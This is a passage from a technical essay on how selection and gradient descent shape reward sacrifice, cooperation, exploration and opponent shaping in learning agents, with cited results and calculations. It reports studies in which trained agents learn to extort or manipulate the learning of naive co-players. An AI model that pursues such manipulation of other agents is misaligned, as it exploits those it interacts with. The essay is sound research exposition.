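Accuracy in the control rose by 29 percentage points, but with only ten runs this was not statistically significant. Rewriting alone may therefore have a sizeable effect, which experiments without such a control may mistake for an effect of selection. The market that charged for length still ended far below the control, so selection clearly mattered there. Selection also reduced accuracy, which had no price in that market, because the model needs to write out its working to get the sums right. The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had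 no memory of earlier rounds, so planning can't explain the change.

The arithmetic market confirms that selection on prompts can change a trait that nobody scored, although the market is not a social dilemma. In a dilemma, cooperation could rise or fall in the same way if it was correlated with a trait that the outer loop scored.

### When cooperators can answer defection

Selection can favour cooperation without matching or group scores if agents withhold cooperation from those who exploit them. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had language models write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then let the strategies compete in simulated evolution. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the test with four newer models.

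Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each style of prompt, then turned them into code. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds. A population of 12 agents evolved, with higher-earning attitudes tending to spread, until all 12 had the same attitude. The table shows how often that attitude was aggressive in 500 runs, using the most direct style of prompt. In the noisy conditions, each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

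| Model | Equal start | Equal start, noisy | Eight of 12 start aggressive | Eight of 12 start aggressive, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected by chance** | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Without noise, selection worked strongly against aggression. With GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, aggressive strategies earned about 1.1 points a round against cooperative ones, while two cooperative strategies playing each other earned 3 each. The cooperative strategies soon stopped cooperating with an aggressive opponent, so most of the benefit of cooperation went to other cooperators. Noise disrupts this, because a strategy may punish a partner for a move the partner did not choose. In the noisy games that began with an aggressive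 majority, the results were not far from chance.

Better-written aggressive strategies also weakened the effect. After Claude Sonnet 4.6 had criticised and revised its own strategies, aggression took over in 23% of noiseless runs from an equal start, up from 2%. With eight aggressive agents at the start, the figure rose from 12% to 59%. All three attitudes were present from the start of these experiments, so the results show which one spreads, not whether selection can produce a new one.

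Retaliation is harder in a large group because withholding cooperation hurts everybody. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each ran an assistant with either a selfish or a collective attitude. Users tended to copy others who earned more. The assistants could see how many players had cooperated in the previous round but not which ones. In one of the three games, players decide whether to put 1 point into a fund, which the game doubles and divides equally. A contributor gets back half a point in a group of four and about 0.03 points in a group of 64. With larger groups, the population became mostly selfish and total welfare was low.

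### How the size of the population changes the winner

Selection can favour opposite behaviours in the same game, depending on who competes with whom. Huynh, Pham and colleagues showed this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), in which language models played a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, there is a fixed risk that all six lose everything they have kept. A player's fair share is 2 per round.

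Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always paid exactly that. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool just short. Huynh and colleagues measured the payoffs of mixed groups and used them to calculate which of five models would take over a population if agents tended to copy higher earners.

If one agent in a population of fair-sharers skips the last payment, every group it joins ends with 118 in the pool. The skipper has kept 22 units and each of the others has kept 20, so it always comes out ahead within the group. If the population has only six agents, they are all in that group. In a larger population, a fair-sharer sometimes plays in a group without the skipper, where the pool reaches its target and the fair-sharer keeps its 20 units for certain. The table gives the expected payoffs, assuming both types always play this way.

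| Risk of losing everything | Skipper | Fair-sharer, population of 6 | Fair-sharer, population of 7 | Fair-sharer, population of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 19.8 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| **50%** | 11.0 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 18.3 |
| **90%** | 2.2 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 16.9 |

With six agents, the skipper leads at every level of risk. With seven, fair-sharers lead when the risk is 50% or 90%, but at a risk of 10% the skipper still leads even in a population of 30, because the expected loss from missing the target is so small.

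The full calculation by Huynh and colleagues, which follows each takeover from start to finish, gives the same pattern. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen. At a risk of 90%, groups of the selected models reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, with the switch from Qwen to Gemini occurring at seven or eight agents. The favoured model can change if selection is weak or if one of the five models is absent, so the result applies only to this set of models.

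Scoring groups can also reverse the outcome. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and others in which prompts collapsed into defection when they evolved under individual selection but stayed cooperative under group selection. The reward networks in Cleanup had shown the same difference under random matching, with agents that learned by gradient descent.

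## What do agents learn when the outer objective covers many episodes?

In the past-self dilemma, Krueger and colleagues wanted learners to ignore later rounds, but selection made some of them cooperate anyway. Other researchers want agents to accept a poor episode now in exchange for better ones later, so they score them on a whole series of episodes. The incentivized episode is then the whole series rather than a single game or attempt.

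When the outer objective covers many episodes, agents can learn to give up reward in early episodes to earn more in later ones, whether the outer loop selects among agents or follows a gradient. But some agents trained on the total reward of a series of episodes never learn to do this.

### How a late reward reaches an early action

Suppose a series has K episodes, and the agent's total rewards in them are G₁, G₂ and so on up to G_K. Training tries to maximise the expected value of

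G₁ + G₂ + … + G_K

The carry-over between episodes is usually the agent's memory of what has happened so far. For an action in episode k, the policy gradient update is

learning rate × score × (rest of episode k's reward + G_{k+1} + … + G_K)

Later rewards stop cancelling out when the agent can remember what the action revealed and use it.

For example, suppose an agent spends the whole series in one building and opens one of two doors in each episode. The left door always pays 4. The right door always pays 10 in 30% of buildings and always pays nothing in the others. Opening the right door first earns 3 on average, which is 1 less than the left door pays. But an agent that remembers the result can choose the better door from then on, and will average 5.8 per episode. Compared with always opening the left door, trying the right door first therefore gains

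1.8 × (K − 1) − 1

The gain from trying the right door first is −1 for a single episode, 0.8 for two and 15.2 for ten. If the agent tries that door first with probability p, the average push towards doing so is p(1 − p) times this gain. Gradient descent therefore makes this choice less likely when the objective covers one episode and more likely when it covers two or more.

Learning can also carry over through the weights. In MAML, an agent collects experience, updates its weights by gradient descent, and acts again with the new weights. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights to improve performance after the update. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that MAML's calculation ignores how the starting weights determine what experience the agent collects, so an early action gets no credit for providing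 useful data. They added the missing term, the score of the early actions multiplied by the later reward. In a grid world whose rules changed from task to task, the corrected method learned faster than MAML, although MAML eventually did about as well. They left open whether the new term works by encouraging exploration.

### Learning to explore

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to adapt quickly to new tasks. The inner loop is the agent's adjustment to one task, often through memory alone, and the outer loop is the slower training that changes the weights across many tasks. Gradient descent, which was the inner loop in PBT, is usually the outer loop here.

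Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) developed an early method, *RL²*. They trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next. They kept the memory between episodes of the same task and cleared it before each new task. The network also received its past actions and rewards as inputs. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this leads to exploration because an agent that learns about its task sooner has more episodes left to use that knowledge.

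Duan and colleagues tested RL² on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown odds. Each pull counts as an episode. With ten machines and 100 pulls, the average totals were:

| Strategy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| **Random choice** | 49.9 |
| **Greedy choice** | 77.1 |
| **Gittins index, a near-optimal method designed by hand** | 82.8 |
| **RL²** | 83.5 |

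The greedy strategy always picks the machine with the highest expected payout given the evidence so far, so it never gives up expected reward to learn about the machines. RL² earned 6.4 points more than the greedy strategy, which is a fair measure of how much exploration helped in this problem.

Their maze experiment is a weaker example of sacrifice. The agent had to find a target whose position stayed the same throughout the series, and the best plan was to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target afterwards. But the agent had to search to earn any reward in the first episode, so it gave up little or no reward by exploring.

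RL² did worse on longer problems. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it earned a reward of 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy, and it matched the index's performance, so reinforcement learning had failed to find a better strategy that the network was capable of carrying out.

### Why the sacrifice may never be learned

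*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) describes how training can fail to produce such behaviour. Exploring increases the total reward only if the agent then makes good use of what it finds, and an untrained agent can't do this reliably. At first, exploration therefore lowers the total reward, and training discourages it. Once the agent has stopped exploring, it no longer gets the experience that could teach it to use what it finds.

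The building with two doors shows how severe the trap can be. Suppose that after trying the right door, the agent picks the better door in each later episode with probability q. Its average reward in those episodes is 1.2 + 4.6q, compared with 4 for an agent that always opens the left door. Trying the right door is worthwhile in a series of two episodes only if q is above about 83%, and in a series of ten only if q is above about 63%. Below about 61%, it isn't worthwhile in a series of any length. An agent that chooses at random after trying the right door averages 3.5 in later episodes, so each additional episode increases its loss by half a point.

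Norman and Clune tested this on a bandit problem with 100 pulls. The first machine always gave a reward of 0.5. The others averaged zero across problems, but the best of them usually gave more than 0.5. In four of five RL² runs, the agent learned to pull only the first machine and scored 50. The average over all five runs was 56.1, so the remaining run must have scored about 80. Their own method, First-Explore, averaged 127.7.

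RL² did well when the first machine gave no reward, even though every reward in this version was the same or lower. This is good evidence that having to give up a sure reward caused the failure. The same pattern appeared in a grid world with hidden rewards and penalties, where RL² and two related methods did reasonably well when no hidden location carried a penalty but hardly explored when two-thirds of them did.

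First-Explore trains two policies. The exploit policy is trained to maximise reward in its episode, given everything in memory. The explore policy is rewarded only for how well the exploit policy does next, so it isn't penalised for low rewards during exploration. After training, the designers choose how many episodes to explore before switching. First-Explore also beat RL² in the task versions that required no sacrifice of early reward, so its lead may partly reflect other differences in training.

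Stadie and colleagues had earlier proposed E-RL², which uses a single policy but sets the rewards from designated exploratory episodes to zero when calculating the gradient. The agent still sees those rewards as they come in. In the grid world with changing rules, the team had observed that RL² agents found one goal and then stopped exploring. E-RL² achieved the best final results there.

Both remedies resemble the rule in the StarCraft example, where the developer scored only the last game. Early losses don't count against the agent, so exploration can be worthwhile even before the agent is good at using what it finds. One drawback, noted in *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), is that the agent has fewer rewards to learn from. Norman and Clune point out that penalties also have little effect on an explore policy, so a cooking robot trying a new recipe might endanger people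 or damage the kitchen. They suggest adding a separate safety penalty.

In this trap, the objective includes the later reward from the start, but the agent can't yet earn it. This differs from PBT's greediness, in which selection removes agents before they benefit from their sacrifices.

### Changing how another agent learns

An agent can also give up reward to influence what another agent learns. This is opponent shaping, which *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines as acting to manipulate the learning, and hence the later behaviour, of other participants. The influence carries over between episodes through the other agent's weights, which persist when the game resets.

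*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) studied this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 3 and the defector loses nothing. The simplest opponent was a naive learner, which treats the other player as a fixed part of its environment and adjusts its policy after each episode to raise its own reward. Two naive learners usually end up defecting against each other.

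Lu and colleagues trained an agent called M-FOS to maximise its reward over a series of 100 episodes. Between episodes, it took both players' current policies as input and chose its own next policy. Against a naive learner, it began with tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Since tit-for-tat rewards cooperation, the naive learner became more cooperative. M-FOS then switched between outright defection and extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation worthwhile for the other player while keeping most of the benefit.

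Tit-for-tat initially earns less than constant defection. Against a co-player that cooperates at random half the time, it averages −1.5 per round, compared with −1 for constant defection. But constant defection would teach the naive learner to defect, and both players would soon lose 2 points a round.

Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately with a policy gradient method and with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the highest-scoring networks and makes random changes to copies of their weights. They ran each experiment ten times. The table gives average rewards per round, with M-FOS first and its opponent second.

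| Opponent | M-FOS trained by gradient | M-FOS trained by selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −0.51 / −2.14 | −0.745 / −1.69 |
| **LOLA** | −1.03 / −1.02 | −0.73 / −2.09 |
| **M-MAML** | −0.84 / −1.52 | −0.67 / −1.86 |

LOLA accounts for how its policy will affect the opponent's next update, but it looks only one update ahead. M-MAML is a naive learner with a starting policy chosen to do well over the whole series. Both versions of M-FOS scored above −1, the score for mutual cooperation, against the naive learner, so long-range shaping doesn't depend on one kind of outer optimiser. The version trained by gradient did better against the naive learner, and the version trained by selection did better against LOLA and M-MAML. LOLA scored only −1.30 against the naive learner, even though it had an exact model of how that learner updates.

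Unlike PBT, this genetic algorithm had no inner loop training the same network to maximise reward in each episode. The results show that selection can find a strategy that makes sacrifices over many episodes, but not that it can preserve such a strategy when gradient descent pushes against it.

Two M-FOS agents can also learn to cooperate. Lu and colleagues first trained each agent against naive learners, then gradually replaced those opponents with other M-FOS agents. The agents settled on a strategy close to tit-for-tat and averaged a reward of −1.01, almost exactly the reward for mutual cooperation.

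### Giving the right credit for influence

M-FOS had unusually good information in these games, because it could read its opponent's policy and Lu and colleagues calculated expected rewards exactly. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) removed both advantages. Their agents saw only the moves in past episodes, and the naive learners updated after playing a batch of 16 games in parallel.

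The batch makes it easy to miscalculate the value of a sacrifice. Suppose that an agent loses 1 point by cooperating at a certain moment, and that doing so in all 16 games would change the co-player enough to earn the agent 5 more points in each later game. Cooperating in only one game has about a sixteenth of this effect, so it adds about 5/16 of a point to each later game. Over the 16 later games, the total gain is about 5 points, for a loss of 1. An algorithm that compares the full loss with the gain in a single later game weighs 1 point against 0.31, so it trains the agent to defect.

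Meulemans and colleagues derived the correct rule for assigning credit, which divides the current episode's reward by the number of parallel games and averages later rewards over all of them. They compared it with the M-FOS rule, which leaves out the division, and with a rule that follows each game separately, using series of 20 ten-round episodes. With the correct rule, agents seldom defected early on and exploited the naive learner towards the end. With the other two, they defected from the start and earned less. All three rules were meant to maximise reward over the same series, so the difference came from how they assigned credit for later reward.

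The agents' learned behaviour also depended on their training partners. Agents that met only naive learners learned to extort them. When three-quarters of the partners were naive and the rest were shaping agents, the shaping agents learned to cooperate with one another while still exploiting the naive ones. A group of only shaping agents fell into mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues explain that an agent learns from naive partners that its behaviour can influence others, while partners that resist extortion push it towards cooperation.

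A similar pattern appeared in a two-player version of Cleanup. Naive learners did more of the cleaning than the agents shaping them, but still earned more than they did when playing agents trained with the other rules. These results come from only five runs per condition in small games, but they show that a multi-episode objective can teach an agent to cooperate early without giving it any concern for its co-player's reward.

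### Language models that learn from failed attempts

Researchers have recently applied the same objective to language models. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, on series of up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a reflection on what went wrong, and the attempt and the reflection were added to its prompt for the next attempt. The series ended as soon as the model succeeded.

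The LaMer training method credits each action with the remaining reward from its own attempt, plus 0.6 times the reward from the next attempt and 0.36 times the reward from the one after that. The baseline used the same policy gradient method but trained on each attempt separately. The tasks were Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), MineSweeper, and Webshop (a simulated shopping site). The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

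| Task | Separate attempts: first try | Separate attempts: within three tries | LaMer: first try | LaMer: within three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sokoban** | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| **MineSweeper** | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| **Webshop** | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse on the first try but much better overall, as we would expect if the model had learned to use its first attempt partly to gather information. Both tasks hide information that an attempt can uncover. In Sokoban, where the whole board is visible from the start, LaMer did no worse on the first try.

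If we count a success as 1 point on the first try, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, the trade was worthwhile under LaMer's own objective. LaMer averages about 0.60 points on MineSweeper, compared with 0.54 for separate training, and 0.79 on Webshop, compared with 0.74. These scores use a discount factor of 0.6 between attempts, but LaMer would stay ahead on both tasks with any factor above about 0.36.

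But LaMer's lower first-try scores may come from less training on first attempts rather than a learned strategy of holding back. To keep the amount of data equal, Jiang and colleagues trained LaMer on eight series per task and the comparison model on 24 separate attempts, so LaMer trained on only a third as many first attempts.

The reflections are a clearer case of credit assignment across episodes. Writing a reflection earns no reward itself, so LaMer uses the reward from the next attempt to train the model to write them. On Sokoban, the model succeeded within three tries 34.8% of the time when it was shown only its earlier attempts, and 55.9% of the time when it was also shown its reflections. On Webshop, removing the reflections made almost no difference.

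What the model had learned about using several attempts also helped it on types of task missing from its training. Jiang and colleagues trained it on four types of household chore in a text-based simulation and tested it on two others. LaMer completed 81.0% of the tasks of one type and 50.2% of the other, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

*MAGE* (2026) extends this kind of training to games against other agents. A language model plays a series of episodes against an opponent drawn from a pool and writes reflections between episodes. The opponent doesn't learn during the series, so the model can gain by working out the opponent's habits but not by changing them. Training uses only the reward from the final episode, so the model isn't penalised for losing earlier games.

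## How strong is selection compared with gradient descent?

When an outer loop favours a sacrifice that the inner loop punishes, the outcome depends on which loop changes the agents more between one comparison and the next. Carlsmith suspects the outer loop is often weaker. He writes that keeping the best of 1,000 StarCraft agents may, depending on the details, exert "a much weaker degree of selection pressure" than gradient descent. He considers looser outer loops, such as researchers' choices of training method, weak enough to ignore.

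Carlsmith gives no numbers for this claim. We can supply some by counting the information each loop uses, or by calculating how far each loop moves a particular habit. The first strongly supports his claim, but the second shows that selection can still move a habit further than gradient descent does.

### How many bits selection supplies

A developer who keeps only the best of 1,000 agents adds at most log₂(1,000), or about 10, bits of information to the result, however long the agents trained beforehand. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and ten such questions can single out any one of 1,024 agents.

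PBT's usual rule, which replaces the bottom 20% with copies of the top 20%, is gentler. We can measure it by the relative entropy of the new population to the old one:

sum over agents of new share × log₂(new share ÷ old share)

On average, an agent in the top fifth goes from one place in the population to two, so its logarithm is 1. Agents in the middle keep one place each, so theirs is 0. Agents in the bottom fifth have no share left and add nothing. The top fifth now fills 40% of the places, which makes the total 0.4 bits. (PBT draws the agents to copy at random, so some get several copies and others get none. This raises the figure to about 0.47 in a large population, but the extra 0.07 comes from the luck of the draw and has nothing to do with fitness.)

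At 0.4 bits per comparison, a habit can at most double its share of the population each time, on average. If one agent in 1,000 has the habit, PBT needs at least ten comparisons to spread it to a majority, whereas keeping only the best agent can do so in one.

These bits do not add up indefinitely. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, ordinary PBT compared 32 agents every million steps for a billion steps. That is about 1,000 comparisons, or 400 bits at 0.4 bits each, but picking one of the 32 starting agents takes only 5 bits. Once the whole population descends from a single agent, as in the family trees that Jaderberg and colleagues drew, selection can act only on differences that have appeared since. Most of what a long PBT run can select for must therefore come from differences that the inner loop keeps producing.

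### How many bits gradient descent supplies

For language models, *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that a policy gradient method gets roughly one bit from each episode, which here means one complete answer, because it receives only a single score for that answer. In supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce a given text, every token provides a signal, so the information grows with the length of the text.

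In one experiment, a model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 maths problems. At one bit per answer, training supplied at most 320,000 bits in total. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million answers, which gives 5.3 million bits by the same calculation.

Thinking Machines therefore expected that reinforcement learning would need to adjust very few numbers. They tested this with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. The smallest version adds about three million numbers to a model with eight billion weights. On the maths problems, it learned as well as training that adjusted every weight. The result fits the estimate of one bit per answer but does not measure it, since a small set of weights might suffice for other reasons.

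When the only scores are right and wrong, an answer supplies at most one bit, and it supplies that much only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1% or 99%, it supplies about 0.08 bits. When training subtracts the average score for a group of answers to the same problem, as it did here, a problem that the model always or never solves produces no update.

Even so, the inner loop usually receives far more information than the outer loop. Each of Carlsmith's StarCraft agents plays 100 games, so the eventual winner could get up to 100 bits from wins and losses before the developer's choice adds 10. In the DeepMind experiments with Cleanup and Harvest, PBT did not intervene on any agent during its first four million steps, or 4,000 episodes. At one bit per episode, gradient descent had received 4,000 bits before the first comparison, which could add about 0.4 bits. The true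 ratio was probably larger, because those agents got a reward for every apple rather than one score per episode.

The gap is even wider when a language model learns to predict text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the upper limit on information at about 16 bits per token, because each token is one of 50,000 to 100,000 possibilities. A single token could therefore supply more information than choosing the best of 1,000 agents.

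The two loops use similar amounts of information only when comparisons are very frequent. In the past-self dilemma with a comparison interval of one round, PBT supplies 0.4 bits for each reward the inner loop receives. The reward has four possible values, so it carries at most 2 bits.

### Why a count of bits can mislead

A loop that uses little information may still have a large effect on one behaviour if the information is mostly about that behaviour. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes this argument about policy gradients. They get far fewer bits of information than text prediction does, yet they can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten steps, while text prediction would achieve almost nothing in that many. They also do better than training the model to reproduce its own successful answers, although that method gets a signal from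 every token.

The proposed explanation is that a reward for solving the problem concerns only what matters for success, while most of the signal from a text concerns wording that doesn't affect success. The author calls the argument speculative and limits it to models already close to the desired behaviour. Learning a language from scratch would still take far more bits than rewards can supply.

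If the argument is right, Carlsmith's claim does not follow from the number of bits alone. But selection's few bits are not precisely targeted either. In the past-self dilemma, when half of 1,000 learners cooperated 90% of the time and half 10%, one round of copying raised the number of cooperative learners from 500 to about 607. The relative entropy between the mixtures before and after copying is about 0.03 bits. The rest of the 0.4 bits came from copying agents whose last two moves were lucky.

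Most of the information gradient descent receives is also about things other than any particular habit. A StarCraft agent's 100 bits concern everything that affects winning. In the dilemma, the inherited point changes the reward a great deal but has no effect on the average update. To compare the two loops on a particular habit, we have to measure how each loop changes that habit.

### The Price equation

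Biologists have a formula for this, named after George Price. For a population of constant size, as in PBT, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + average of (w × Δz)

Here z is an agent's value of some trait, such as how often it cooperates, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average z. The term w is the number of places an agent and its copies fill after selection, and Δz is the change in the trait between the agent and each of those successors.

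The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when agents with more of the trait end up with more copies. The other term covers all changes to the trait within a line of descent, which in PBT come mainly from the inner loop. The equation is an identity that holds for any population, so we can't use it to predict anything until we fill in the terms.

Suppose five agents cooperate with probabilities 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The average is 0.5. PBT replaces the first agent with a copy of the last, so the values of w are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2. The average of w × z is 0.58, and subtracting the old average gives a covariance of 0.08. If gradient descent then lowers every agent's probability by 0.01, the inner-loop term is −0.01, and the average should rise by 0.07. The new probabilities are 0.69, 0.39, 0.49, 0.59 and 0.69, which average 0.57, as predicted.

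### The balance in the past-self dilemma

To see when selection for cooperation keeps pace with gradient descent, suppose a large population of learners has cooperation rates that average 0.5, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.1. Suppose also that the interval is at least two rounds, so each learner's inherited point comes from its own last move.

The inner-loop term comes from the policy gradient calculation. In each round, REINFORCE raises θ by α × ½p(1 − p) on average, where α is the learning rate and p is the probability of cooperating. A small rise in θ lowers p by p(1 − p) times as much. The average fall in p per round is therefore

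α × ½p²(1 − p)²

At p = 0.5 this is α/32, so over an interval the inner loop lowers cooperation by about αT/32. This estimate treats every learner as if it cooperated exactly half the time, which overstates the fall by about 8%. It also assumes that p changes little during the interval.

For the selection term, suppose that PBT scores each learner by its reward in the last round.

1. A learner's expected reward is (p − 1)/2, so one that cooperates 0.1 more often than average earns 0.05 more.
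2. Because the moves are random, single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.55. A difference of one standard deviation in cooperation therefore corresponds to only one eleventh of a standard deviation in reward.
3. If the rewards followed a bell curve, the top fifth would average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom fifth 1.4 below it. Replacing one fifth with the other would raise the average by 0.2 × 2.8 = 0.56 standard deviations.
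4. Cooperation would rise by 0.56 × 1/11 × 0.1, or about 0.005.

The two terms cancel when αT/32 = 0.005, so αT is about 0.16. At a learning rate of 0.01, selection would be at least as strong as gradient descent at intervals of up to 16 rounds. At a rate of 0.1, it would be weaker at any interval longer than one round.

However, a bell curve is a poor description of a reward that takes only four values. About 24% of the learners in this population get the highest reward and another 24% get the lowest, so everyone in the top 20% has the highest reward and everyone in the bottom 20% has the lowest. These two groups are equally cooperative on average, as in the earlier example with halves that cooperated 70% and 30% of the time. In a large population, the exact 20% rule therefore doesn't raise cooperation at all, and the inner loop outweighs selection at any learning rate.

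The estimate of 0.005 is still reasonable for outer loops that use the whole range of scores. The table compares it with alternatives.

| Population and scoring | Rise in cooperation per comparison | αT at which the inner loop cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| **Spread 0.1, last reward, bell-curve estimate** | 0.005 | 0.16 |
| **Spread 0.1, last reward, exact 20% rule** | 0 | None |
| **Spread 0.1, last reward, copying in proportion to the exponential of fitness** | 0.004 | 0.14 |
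| **Spread 0.1, average of last ten rewards, 20% rule** | 0.027 | 0.86 |
| **Half at 90% and half at 10%, last reward, exact 20% rule** | 0.086 | About 15 |

The exponential rule in Borghi and colleagues' model comes close to the bell-curve estimate because it also distinguishes learners that cooperated twice from those that defected twice. Averaging ten rewards, as Jaderberg and colleagues did in the original PBT, removes much of the luck from the score and makes selection about five times as effective.

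In the last row, where the learners fall into two extreme groups, the ratio of selection to gradient descent rises from 0.16 to about 15, nearly a hundred times as high, although the game and the learning algorithm are the same. The learners now differ enough for selection to act on, and gradient descent is slow to change learners whose habits are already strong. Because the ratio depends so much on the population, no single value can describe the strength of selection relative to gradient descent.

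### Interval, population size and learning rate

The balance between selection and gradient descent explains why Krueger and colleagues saw more cooperation with shorter intervals. Over 100 rounds, the inner loop makes 100 updates whether the interval is 10 rounds or 100, but the shorter interval allows ten comparisons instead of one and so has ten times the selective effect.

The effect of population size is harder to explain. Larger populations cooperated more in the experiments, but the Price equation has no term for population size, and the exact 20% rule should raise cooperation slightly more in small populations. In a population of ten with a spread of 0.1, chance sometimes leaves fewer than two learners with the highest reward. Learners that cooperated twice then take the remaining places in the top 20%, and cooperation rises by about 0.0026 per comparison on average. With 100 learners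 the rise is about 0.0003, and with 1,000 it is practically zero.

Population size must therefore affect selection mainly through the variety among the learners. The selection term grows with the square of the spread, so under the bell-curve estimate, doubling the spread to 0.2 raises the gain per comparison from 0.005 to about 0.02. Large populations contain more extreme learners at the start, as Krueger and colleagues pointed out, and they keep their variety for longer. Random copying alone would halve the variance of a population of ten in about 12 comparisons, and that of a population of 1,000 in about 1,150. Noise in the inner loop restores some variety, but slowly. After ten updates at a learning rate of 0.1, learners that started out identical have a spread of only about 0.02.

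The learning rate matters because selection can change it. Krueger and colleagues drew the starting rates between 0.01 and 1 on a logarithmic scale, so about half were below 0.1. At the average rate of about 0.21, gradient descent lowers cooperation by roughly 0.007 per round, which is more than the bell-curve estimate of the gain from selection, even at an interval of one round. If every learner had kept a rate of that size, PBT should have had great difficulty producing cooperation.

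But the learners did not all change at the same speed. If two learners start out cooperating half the time, then after ten rounds of the average update, one with a learning rate of 1 cooperates about 25% of the time. One with a rate of 0.01 still cooperates 49.7% of the time, and its expected reward is about 0.12 higher. Selection therefore tends to copy slow learners, and the copies inherit the low rate along with the weights. As the typical rate falls, so does αT, and selection can maintain cooperation more easily.

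The random changes to the learning rate may add to this. If PBT multiplies every learner's rate by 0.8 or 1.2 with equal chance, as in the original method, one decrease and one increase together leave 96% of the original rate. After 100 comparisons, the typical rate would be about 13% of its starting value, even if learning rates had no effect on selection. Krueger and colleagues did not report how the rates changed over the runs, so the contribution of slow learners is a prediction that a replication could check.

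### Comparisons between evolution and policy gradients

Researchers have compared selection and gradient descent mostly by how well the resulting agents perform. Evolution strategies replace the gradient calculation with many small random changes to a network's weights. They score each altered copy and move the weights towards the changes that scored well. Each copy returns only one score to guide the changes to every weight, whereas a policy gradient method can calculate a direction for every weight from each episode.

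However, nothing built into an evolution strategy limits its optimisation to a single episode. If it scored each altered copy of the policy by its average reward over a long run of the past-self dilemma, it would push the policy towards cooperation, because that average rises steadily with the probability of cooperating.

Hybrid methods combine the two approaches. Khadka and Tumer added evolution in a population of policies to a gradient-based learner in 2018. A recent hybrid comes from Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Policy Optimization*, or EPO for short. All the agents in EPO share one network, and each also has a short list of numbers that makes it behave differently from the others. The method works as follows:

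- Selection keeps the lists of the best agents and replaces the others with averages of two lists plus some random noise. It never copies the network's weights.
- Gradient descent trains both the shared network and the lists.
- One master agent learns from the experience of the whole population, and the other agents learn only from their own.

In the tests, simulated robot arms with hands had to pick up, throw or turn objects. The table gives the average number of successes per episode over five runs. PPO is a standard policy gradient method without selection. The PBT version trained eight PPO agents with different settings and replaced the worst at intervals. SAPG pooled the experience of six agents but did not select among them. EPO used 64 agents. Every method used the same total number of simulated environments.

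| Task | PPO | PBT | SAPG | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One arm, picking up** | 0.1 | 24.8 | 31.6 | 32.1 |
| **One arm, throwing** | 12.4 | 9.4 | 11.5 | 16.4 |
| **One arm, turning** | 1.2 | 1.9 | 26.2 | 36.7 |
| **Two arms, picking up** | 0.3 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 24.1 |
| **Two arms, turning** | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 35.8 |

PBT did much better than PPO when one arm had to pick up an object, but slightly worse at throwing. Comparing EPO with SAPG shows the effect of selection better, since both pool experience, but EPO also had over ten times as many agents. To separate the effect of selection from that of population size, Wang and colleagues removed selection from EPO and kept the larger population. Without selection, the larger population did no better than the smaller one on the two-arm tasks, and did worse on the easier task of picking up an object with one arm. With selection, performance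 kept improving as they raised the number of agents from 8 to 64.

Selection made a large difference in the tasks where policy gradients alone made almost no progress. After ten billion steps on the two-arm turning task, PPO still succeeded less than once per episode. An agent that hardly ever succeeds has little to learn from, so a few bits of selection in favour of agents that do succeed can improve performance a lot.

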